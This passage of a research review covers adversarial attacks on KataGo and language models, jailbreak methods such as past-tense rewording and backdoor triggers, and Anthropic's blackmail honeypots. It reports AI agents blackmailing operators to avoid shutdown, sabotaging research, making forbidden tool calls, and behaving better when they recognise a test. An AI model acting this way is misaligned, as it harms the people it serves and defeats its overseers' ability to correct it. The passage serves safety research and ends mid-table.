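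Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks. In the table, the old attack is one whose positions KataGo had already trained on. The last column compares the total computation used for the fresh attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computation used for KataGo.

| KataGo network | Old attack's win rate | Fresh cyclic attacker's win rate, 4,096 positions per move | Fresh cyclic attacker's win rate, more search | Fresh attacker's computation |
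|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 0% (32 positions) | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 positions) | 13% |
| December 2023 | 0% (search not stated) | 65% | 27% (65,536 positions) | 13% |
| May 2024 | 3% (4,096 positions) | 75% | 56% (65,536 positions) | 9% |

The old attack in the last row is the attacker that had beaten the December 2023 network. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that attacker's games to the training, and the attacker's win rate at 4,096 positions dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, elongated ring and won 75% of its games.

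This last attacker also beat networks from before Wu's February correction. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 positions, it won 35% of games, more than the 27% won by the attacker trained on that network. So the weakness to large rings existed before Wu corrected the smaller ring, and the correction did not remove it. Pelrine imitated the large-ring attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The fix was narrow, whereas a person who can stop one variant in this class can almost certainly stop them all.

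### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness of the December 2023 network unrelated to rings. They started training from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack, so that it would explore other strategies. It learned to lead KataGo into placing a stone that let the attacker capture two stones. KataGo could normally recapture, but Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker had arranged the stones so that this rule applied. One of the attacker's groups, which had been effectively lost, then survived and changed the result of the game.

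This *gift attack* was trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Its win rate fell sharply when KataGo searched more than about 1,000. Wu suspects that the network never learned that the repetition rule can matter, because in more than 99.9% of positions it does not. He found that the network's predictions for positions from the attack stayed the same when he changed which version of the rule applied. The same arrangement of stones occurs in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless.

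The gift attack exploits a different cause, so it belongs to a separate failure class, and its success is not evidence that the cyclic correction was narrow. The correction did not create the weakness either, since Wu found that older networks also misjudge gift positions. After he added gift positions to the training, the gift attacker lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 positions per move. That may be another narrow fix. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against that network, but they started from a cyclic attacker, so it did little to test other gift positions.

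### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's hand-made positions covered the variants that people had thought of or come across. In their second defence, *iterated adversarial training*, Tseng and colleagues used trained attackers to find variants. They started with the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then continued training the attacker against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general skill.

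KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games when searching 256 positions per move. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because the training data still included games from all of them. In the ninth round, searching 300 positions per move, it won about 97% of its training games against the eighth attacker.

Tseng and colleagues then tested the final network with three new attackers. One continued training from the eighth attacker. The other two started from versions of the original attacker and had never played against the networks from the intermediate rounds.

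| Fresh attacker | Win rate at 512 positions per move | Win rate at 4,096 | Win rate at 65,536 | Computation relative to the defended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from round eight | not stated | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Started from an early, non-cyclic version | 81% | 4% | not stated | 5% |
| Started from the finished cyclic version | 91% | 5% | not stated | 9% |

All three learned cyclic attacks. The second induced KataGo to build a ring held together by pairs of stones that are normally safe connections, then threatened to cut one of these connections. KataGo protected it by filling one of its own last liberties, and lost the ring on the next move. It could instead have captured one of the many attacking stones that were about to be captured. Tseng and colleagues call this the atari attack, after the Go term for a group that can be captured on the next move. The attack still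 wins by capturing a ring, so it is better seen as an unusual variant of the cyclic class, although their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists it with the gift attack as a qualitatively new strategy.

The attackers from the nine rounds also stayed within the class. The second built a very large group inside the ring, while the fourth to sixth built a small one. The seventh and eighth added *kos*, in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone, and the ninth used a small diamond of stones. These differences hardly change the defence for a human player, but each new shape could get past a network that had learned to handle the previous ones.

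The training also weakened the network's play. With both sides searching 4,096 positions per move, the final network lost 66% of its games against the original, undefended KataGo, though it was still far stronger than any human.

### Replacing the convolutional network

All the programs known to be vulnerable at the time probably used convolutional networks. In each layer, information about a point on the board reaches only its neighbours, so it needs many layers to cross the board. In the discussion below the online post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggested how this could cause the cyclic weakness. A network can count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This counts each liberty once in a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can circulate, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and overestimates the ring's safety.

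Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right, and he had some evidence for it. When he edited a misjudged position to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, the network's error disappeared. He also thought a correct method of counting would be harder to learn, and that the simple method would be right in more than 99.9% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to replace it.

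To test whether convolution caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can influence every other part within a single layer. The program learned only from self-play. They estimated that it was slightly stronger than the best human players when it searched 65,536 positions per move. In a similar configuration, it won two of three games against professionals.

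The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. After further training, it won 78% when the program searched 65,536. In total, the attacker's training used 4.7 times as much computation as the program's, because the program had trained only briefly. The further training alone used about 73% as much as the program's training. Relative to the defender's training, this attack therefore took much more computation than those on KataGo.

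A simpler test showed that the transformer had the same problem with rings. Tseng and colleagues set up a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning. Searching 512 positions, the transformer gave White an average 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White only a 2% chance. A convolutional network that they trained in the same way for comparison also lost heavily to the attacker trained against the transformer.

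These results show that the weakness can occur without convolution, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that trains only against itself may never have to handle positions that both sides evaluate wrongly.

Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It considerably reduced the original attacker's average success rate, which had been 70%, but did not eliminate the vulnerability. That result is for the old attack, and the corrected KataGo networks also did well against old attacks before new ones beat them.

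### Why each correction covers so little

After Tseng and colleagues published their results, Wu cautioned against giving much weight to the particular variant each attacker found. Cyclic positions differ in many ways. The ring may be large or small, and solidly or loosely connected. It may have a big enclosed space of its own, a small one or none. The inner group may be safe, doomed or undecided. The ring may also be in a race with an outside group, where the first to run out of liberties loses, and each group has its own number of liberties. These features can combine freely, so the number of different situations is enormous.

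Ordinary Go also has a huge number of capturing races, and KataGo handles most of them well because they come up constantly in self-play. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings naturally occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He also thought that practice on ordinary races carries over too little to races involving a ring, so the network needs separate practice on rings and hardly gets any. An attacker will usually find one or two of the remaining weaknesses, more or less by chance, and then concentrate on them, because it has no reason to look for others once it is winning.

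Suppose that cyclic positions differ in six features, each with four possible values, which gives $4^6=4{,}096$ variants. Suppose also that training on one variant corrects the network on that variant and on every variant that differs from it in one feature. Each of the six features has three alternative values, so one correction covers $1+6\times3=19$ variants. Covering all 4,096 takes at least 216 training samples, since $4{,}096/19\approx215.6$.

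If each correction instead reaches variants that differ in up to two features, it covers another 135 variants, because there are 15 pairs of features and each pair has $3\times3=9$ combinations of alternative values. Each correction then covers 154 variants, so 27 samples might be enough.

| Features in which a variant may differ and still be corrected | Variants covered by one sample | Minimum samples for all 4,096 variants | Largest share that nine samples can cover |
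|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 19 | 216 | 4% |
| 2 | 154 | 27 | 34% |
| 3 | 694 | 6 | 100% |

Extending the reach of each correction from one feature to two has the same effect here as collecting eight times as many samples. The minimum also assumes that developers choose samples that hardly overlap. If they choose 216 variants at random and each correction reaches one feature, they will cover only about 63% of the class. Covering 99% takes roughly 990 random samples, and an attacker could still use any of the remaining 40 or so variants.

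Nine rounds of training may provide little more than nine samples in this sense, because a single attacker plays all of each round's many games with much the same ring. More games against it would mostly repeat that variant. Even if the reach were two features, nine attackers could cover at most about a third of the invented class.

The real numbers are unknown, and the reach probably varies by feature, but it is probably greater than zero. Tseng and colleagues tested successive KataGo networks against an attacker they had trained against a different network. Each network resisted it better than the last up to the fourth round, after which performance levelled off. The attacker won about 5% of games against the final network, apparently at 256 positions per move. The network had therefore gained some protection against a ring it had never trained on, but too little to stop a new attack.

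Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal signals for a cyclic position with those for the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. The signals differed strongly in a few places in one layer, and training on cyclic positions altered the signals in those same places. This suggests that the training acted on something related to rings, but it does not show that the network learned a general rule about them.

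### Cheap defences and more expensive attacks

The experiments also give some reason for optimism, because defending against an attack took much less computing than finding it. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used the equivalent of 282 days on one V100 graphics processor to train the defender and 5,114 days, about 18 times as much, to train the attackers. Some rounds of defence took only 8 to 16 processor-days. If researchers could find varied attacks quickly, they could train the network on far more of them with little extra computing. Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient ways to search for attacks, including latent adversarial training, which looks for harmful changes to a network's internal signals instead of its inputs.

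Training also made some attacks harder. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker needed more computation for each gain in win rate against the corrected KataGo than against the original. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, two of the three new attackers in the nine-round experiment won at most 5% of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended program. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same inner shape in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect this was because KataGo's training had left fewer variants that still worked.

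However, attacks did not need steadily more computation. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 processor-days of further training, compared with 1,098 for the one that beat the less-trained December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a slower training schedule and an unlucky choice of ring in the earlier run. Such luck also makes it hard to judge a defence by one failed attack. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against their target networks, but the ninth beat all of those networks, even at 4,096 positions per move. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on weak strategies, and the networks had only seemed robust.

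### KataGo since 2024

In summer 2026 KataGo released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses KataGo, reports that they play much more strongly at about the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It gives no results for cyclic positions.

Stronger play alone would not show that the new networks handle circular groups. In Tseng and colleagues' transformer program, the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program became stronger. The new networks may do better, because they are much stronger than that program and KataGo's training includes positions with circular groups. Researchers would have to attack the new networks to find out. Wu still names circular groups among the problems for Go programs in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of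 Go AI*, an article based on a podcast interview.

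## Language models trained on known harmful prompts and known misconduct

Language model developers have collected known failures and trained models on them, much as KataGo's developer did. They have done this to make chat models refuse harmful requests and, more recently, to correct the conduct of *agents*, models that act through tools such as email, databases and code.

### The past tense

In 2024, many chat models would answer a request they normally refused if the user asked how people had done the same thing in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested this with 100 harmful requests in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. A second language model reworded each request in the past tense up to 20 times, and the attack counted as a success if any version drew a harmful reply. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded for 88% of the requests, compared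 with 1% when they were asked directly. Even with a single attempt, it succeeded 57% of the time.

R2D2, the model that did worst, had gone through adversarial training. Its developers searched for strings of characters that made it comply when added to a harmful request, and trained it to refuse anyway. Rewriting harmful requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98%.

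Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by training it further on 394 past-tense prompts, each paired with a refusal. The prompts covered 50 of the harmful requests, and the other 50 were held out for testing. Every run used the same 394 prompts, mixed with roughly 900 to 19,000 examples of ordinary conversation.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success rate, past tense | Harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused |
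|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix worked on harmful requests outside the model's training data, so it went beyond memorisation. It also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, unless ordinary conversation made up nearly all of the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off. The experiment does not show how far the fix extends beyond this one kind of rewording, because the same procedure produced the training and test prompts. A model that had learned to refuse any question about the past would also have passed, because the test included no harmless historical questions.

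Refusals learned in English usually carry over to other languages better than to the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in two languages but has to represent tenses differently. If so, the kernel $K$ in the one-step calculation would be higher between a request and its translation than between the request and its past-tense version, but they did not measure this. Future-tense attacks also worked but succeeded less often than past-tense ones (61% against GPT-4o), so the models may have learned to treat questions about history as especially harmless.

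### Two ways to miss a harmful prompt

Hu and colleagues explain failures like R2D2's by splitting the error of adversarial training into two parts. The *optimisation error* arises when the search around a training prompt misses the worst nearby change. The *approximation error* arises when the training prompts are a poor sample of the prompts that people could write. Most earlier work on language models tried to reduce the optimisation error by improving the search.

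The two errors also correspond to two kinds of harmful prompt. *Model-specific* prompts, such as nonsense strings that a gradient search found for one model, rarely work on another. *Data-specific* prompts are natural text that would plausibly come before a harmful reply in ordinary language. They tend to work on many models because developers train different models on much of the same text.

To reduce the approximation error, Hu and colleagues needed many data-specific prompts, which meant sampling prompts that fit a given harmful reply. An ordinary language model works in the other direction, estimating the probability of a reply given a prompt. Hu and colleagues therefore used a *diffusion language model*, which starts from text with hidden words and fills them in step by step, at any position. It can keep a reply fixed and fill in the prompt before it.

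They call the method *distributional adversarial training*. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they fixed the opening of a reply that complies with the request and had the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts to go with that opening. They tried the prompts on the model they wanted to protect, scored its replies for harmfulness, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, or 1,600 in total.

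The second stage works on the optimisation error. For each generated prompt $x$, the procedure looks for a change $\delta$ to the prompt's embeddings that makes the harmful reply $y$ more likely and a refusal less likely. Leaving aside the weights on the two terms, it maximises

$$\log p(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta).$$

This quantity is about 4.6 if the harmful reply is 100 times as probable as the refusal, and about −4.6 if the refusal is 100 times as probable. Training then adjusts the model's weights to minimise this quantity despite the change. Another term in the loss penalises departures from the model's original answers to ordinary prompts.

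Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on what the generated prompts can achieve. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the robust risk when the diffusion model supplies the prompts, and $R_{\text{pop}}$ the robust risk on the prompts that really lead to harmful replies. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is the largest size the loss can have. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from the real ones. For each harmful reply, it takes the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts, and then it averages these gaps. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks can differ by at most 0.2. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is 2, which says nothing, because two numbers between −1 and 1 never differ by more than that.

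The theorem covers a full average over the diffusion model's prompts, but training used 16 selected prompts for each of 100 behaviours. The bound does not establish how well such a small, filtered sample approximates that average. The theorem is therefore a reason to want a good generator, but only experiments can show that the method works.

### What the generated prompts achieved

Hu and colleagues tested their method on two models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. The 100 harmful test requests came from a different collection than the training behaviours. They used five attacks for each request: a gradient search for harmful strings, rewriting by another language model, random scrambling of letters and words, repeating the original request 1,000 times, and prompts from the diffusion model.

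The table gives results for Llama 3. The column for any attack shows the share of requests for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Training | Gradient search | Random scrambling | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
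| Search around fixed prompts | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT, which mixes two kinds of search | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts without the search | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The result depends heavily on how the attacks are combined. The five attacks succeed against MixAT only about 17% of the time on average, because four of them almost always fail, but an attacker who can choose among them gets a harmful reply to 77% of the requests. On Qwen2.5, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests after training that searched around fixed prompts, 75% after MixAT, and 18% after distributional adversarial training.

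Neither stage is enough alone, because a model trained only by searching around fixed prompts is still vulnerable to new natural wordings, and one trained only on natural wordings is still vulnerable to scrambled text.

When Hu and colleagues also raised the number of different prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%. The model answered about 40% of the harmless prompts throughout, somewhat fewer than in the table, which may be why 22% is lower than the 32% there. The fall fits the calculation for Go, where each correction covers only a few neighbouring variants and repeating one variant adds little.

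The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 prompts, out of 1,000 candidates for each behaviour, that were most likely to draw the harmful reply, and another on the 16 least likely. The two models were about equally willing to answer harmless prompts, but the first resisted 78% of the diffusion attacks and the second 39%. Even a model trained on a single likely prompt per behaviour resisted 46%. An undefended model already gives roughly the desired answer to most of the unlikely prompts, so training on them corrects little.

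These are large improvements, but attacks could still succeed on 36% of the requests to Llama 3 and 18% of those to Qwen2.5. The trained models also refused more harmless prompts than the originals. Qwen2.5 answered 46% of them, down from 75%, and its scores on two sets of science questions fell by three to five percentage points. When Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the training on Llama 3, their method gave a better trade-off between robustness and willingness to answer than earlier methods at every setting. At a setting where the model was almost as willing to answer as the original, it was as robust as models trained with the earlier methods.

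The strongest attack in the test came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning that generator's style, as with the networks that learned to resist one attack algorithm. The requests and the four other attacks were new, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But none of the five attacks was specifically a translation or a past-tense rewording, even though these failures motivated the method. Hu and colleagues list the method's dependence on one type of diffusion model as a limitation and suggest trying other generators.

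### Refusing in words and acting with tools

A model that refuses every wording of a request in chat may still carry it out as an agent. In that setting, a harmful output is a *tool call*, a structured command such as one to open a patient's record or transfer money.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models from the winter of 2025–26 with simulated tools in fields such as finance, medicine and law. A program checked every tool call against fixed rules. Models made a forbidden call and also refused the request in their written answer 219 times, even when the instructions told them to check authorisation first and to decline requests that broke privacy rules. When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs in which it refused in writing, compared with 7% of such runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

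Claude's figures are lower largely because it avoided tools. With neutral instructions, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, between 76% and 89% included a forbidden one, depending on the model, and Claude was not a clear exception. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which comes after the tool calls, so in some cases the model may have looked at the data before deciding to refuse. A refusal at that point is too late to protect anyone's privacy, but it is a different failure from not recognising the harm.

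Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the transfer more directly. They gave five openly available models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, matched versions of the same requests in plain chat and with tools. With tools and ordinary wording, a model made an unsafe call on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. Larger models did not do consistently better. The versions with tools also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting.

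To find out why refusals got lost, Gupta and colleagues calculated a *refusal direction* for each model by subtracting its average internal signals on harmless chat prompts from the average on harmful ones. Any prompt can be scored along this direction. In four of the five models, harmful requests scored lower when tools were available. In all five, a lower score predicted an unsafe call. In a randomly chosen pair of one safe and one unsafe run, the unsafe run scored lower 76% to 86% of the time.

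Gupta and colleagues reset each score to its value in chat, which prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of the corrected runs, the model made no tool call at all, although a safe call would have been more useful. The weaker signal is therefore only part of the cause, and the refusals that a model learned in chat influence its actions without fully determining them.

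There is some evidence that refusal training can generalize. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models trained only on written refusals, with no tool calls, and then tested on 296 other harmful behaviours with a tool available. In three cases the models called the tool less often for harmful requests, while their use of it for harmless requests stayed at 95% to 99%. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, also called the tool less often for harmful requests, but its use of it for harmless requests fell to 81%. Each result comes from a single training run, so they show only that refusals can sometimes carry over from text to tools.

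### Training against the blackmail tests

Agents can also misbehave when nobody has asked them to. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which an agent in an invented company learned that its operators planned to shut it down and found private information it could use to stop them. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of how the company tried to correct this. *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), describes the experiments.

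Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The researchers measured misconduct as the average over three *honeypots*, scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In these tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained on scenarios very similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers collected about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the scoring model from Anthropic's usual training worked even worse, probably because that model scored such situations inaccurately.

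Next, they generated transcripts in which the assistant still declined the bait but now explained its ethical reasons. To do this, they added an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then deleted the instruction before training. In one transcript, the assistant considered altering performance data, noted that this would be falsifying records, and decided to raise its objections through proper channels. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each data set gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

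One possible reason is that an act of restraint, shown without its reasons, fits many rules. An assistant that leaves a rival system alone could be obeying its instructions, avoiding risk, or refusing to deceive people. Written reasons identify the intended rule, much as a request for fraud in ordinary sentences ruled out the capital-letter rule. Another possibility is that the training taught the model to write out ethical considerations before acting, which then affected its actions. These experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

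### Why the low scores did not carry over

After training on 85 million tokens of such transcripts, misconduct on the three tests fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader audit, in which another AI model puts the trained model into many invented situations and scores its conduct. Training on honeypots did not reduce misconduct in this audit.

The same thing happened in Anthropic's released models. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on these synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the later Claude 4.6 models, which were trained with other methods. Kutasov and colleagues regard the blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure, which probably remains after training on the symptom. They still think direct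 training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting past refusals, because the examples can then cover most of the class.

Anthropic's blackmail tests covered few of the situations in which a model might blackmail someone. The developer Simon Willison quotes the system card that Anthropic published with Haiku 4.5, which says that the test suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often said that it was being tested, and the company did not trust the results to reflect how the model would act in real situations. This makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's later statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

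Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a test of how much this recognition mattered. The model misbehaved in none of 100 honeypots, but in over 80% of them it said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers weakened internal signals that they associated with fictional or test situations, misconduct rose to at most 8–9%, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4 without this interference. Weakening ten randomly chosen signals produced no misconduct, so damage from the interference probably does not explain the increase.

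On 50 research-sabotage scenarios, the same interference raised Sonnet 4.5's misconduct rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Sonnet 4.5 had therefore improved in ways that did not depend on recognising a test, but recognition partly explained its zero rate on the sabotage scenarios. The system card does not establish that training on honeypots taught the model to recognise them, though that would be a plausible side effect.

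Models that avoid blackmail may still engage in other misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new search of simulated workplaces found several other kinds in newer models from several developers, despite progress on the original blackmail test.

### Advice for people facing a dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from training data that looked much less like the tests. In their *difficult advice* data set, a person describes a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant itself faces no temptation and uses no tools. In one example, a security specialist at an electricity company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold,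 says the company's operations staff and leadership should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the approval process.

Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts, so the broader audit is more useful for comparing the two models. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct in that audit, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts.

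To produce each piece of advice, Claude drafted a scenario from a section of Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its models, and then revised the scenario. It wrote a response under an instruction to follow the constitution, compared the response with the relevant section, and rewrote the response to fit that section more closely. Kutasov and colleagues repeated the process without some of these steps.

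| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Honeypots, good conduct only, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, good conduct with ethical reasons, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Honeypots with ethical reasons, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice without revising the scenarios | 2% |
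| Advice without rewriting the responses | 19% |

Not revising the scenarios made no clear difference, since 2% was within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewriting removed most of the benefit. Almost all the improvement depended on the quality of the responses, even though most of the unrevised advice was presumably acceptable. A data set that covers the right subject and a good mix of situations can still have little effect if its answers are mediocre.

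### Missing coverage or old habits

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. The training rewards could have accidentally encouraged it, it could have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training could have left a gap. They settled on the third explanation. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat without tools, while the blackmail tests put the model in the role of an agent.

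A gap in the data explains where good conduct stops, but Kutasov and colleagues attribute the choice of blackmail to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. On their account, a model in a situation its safety training did not cover goes back to what it learned in pretraining. The test resembles the opening of a dramatic story about an AI, and in many such stories the AI turns against people.

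Several results support the idea of missing coverage. In one experiment, researchers took chat exercises that test whether a model refuses harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions, leaving the users' messages unchanged. Although the tools were of no use for the task, adding these exercises to the training made conduct on the honeypots improve slightly faster. Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its usual safety training on a smaller model. This reduced misconduct only a little, and the improvement levelled off early.

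Other results fit better with the model falling back on what it learned in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training associates good conduct with a character called Claude, so under another name the model probably relied more on its general idea of how an AI behaves. The sabotage rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the behavior.

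The researchers also tried to change that general idea directly by training a pretrained model on invented documents, and then on ordinary chat. Only 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behaved well, none of them specifically about blackmail, significantly reduced misconduct on the honeypots. A large, carefully built mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another experiment, with more than 300 million tokens, reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. Adding about 12,000 stories whose characters handled conflict and criticism calmly cut blackmail and other honeypot misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether that theme matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

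These results show that changing a model's expectations about AIs can improve its conduct, but they do not show that stories about hostile AIs caused the blackmail, because good examples can help regardless of the cause.

The success of the advice data also complicates the first explanation. That data was chat without tools, like most of the safety training that had failed to carry over, so the lack of tools cannot fully explain the failure. The older training mostly contained harmful requests or attempts to get past refusals, which a model can handle by judging the user. The honeypots and the advice data require it to weigh a goal against the means of reaching it. The kind of decision probably mattered more than the setting, although both contributed.

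A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, which would have been another narrow outcome. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores across models trained on different documents. Models that remembered more of the constitution also answered open questions about values better and used blackmail less often. The models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

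The improvements also lasted through later training. The researchers took four versions of a smaller model, one with only general training and three also trained on the constitution documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. Conduct improved in every version during this stage, which also counts against the idea that the training rewards had been encouraging misconduct.

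Kutasov and colleagues describe several limits of their methods. They do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encourages that. The honeypots and the audit cover a finite set of situations, so a model that scores zero could still take harmful action on its own in other situations. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. The company has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5, but it has no systematic evidence on how well they work as models grow. The researchers cannot fully explain why documents teach the constitution better than chat does. Other developers may get different results with their own models and training methods.

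## What makes a fix spread to the class

Most of the corrections described so far worked only on variants that resembled the training examples. The clearest exception was the advice data that improved Claude's conduct as an agent. This suggests that a fix spreads when it changes something the members of a class share. Researchers have tried to make such changes deliberately by looking for the part of an input that caused the failure, disturbing the network's internal signals instead of its inputs, or teaching the reason behind the right answer.

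### Finding the cause behind one failure

Some failures have a cause that somebody planted. In a *jailbreak backdoor*, an attacker adds examples to a model's training data so that the model refuses ordinary harmful requests but complies with any that contain a secret phrase, the trigger. The failure class is every harmful request that contains the trigger. Suppose a user reports one harmful reply. The developers don't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. If they only train the model to refuse the reported prompt, the trigger will probably still work in other prompts.

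Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, describe a repair that starts from one such report. Let $x$ be the reported prompt, $r$ the harmful reply, and $e_i$ the embedding of the prompt's $i$-th token. Each token gets the score

$$S_i=\big\|\nabla_{e_i}\big(-\log p(r\mid x)\big)\big\|,$$

which measures how strongly a small change to that token would alter the probability of the reply. Trigger tokens should score much higher than the rest, because the poisoned training tied the model's compliance to them. A clustering algorithm splits the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, so the developers don't need to know how long the trigger is. In the tests, 81% to 91% of the tokens that the method picked out belonged to the trigger, and it usually found over 90% of the trigger's tokens.

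The second stage inserts the suspected tokens, in their original order but at random positions, into 150 other harmful prompts and pairs each with a refusal. The model trains on these, on the same prompts without the trigger, and on 150 harmless prompts. Two more terms in the loss penalise changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters across five kinds of backdoor. The last column shows accuracy on the user's own task, classifying text as positive or negative.

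| Repair | Triggered harmful prompts that still work | Accuracy on the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95–99% | 94–95% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92–97% | 90–94% |
| Patcher without the triggered prompts | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| Patcher without the penalties on other changes | 1–5% | 49% |
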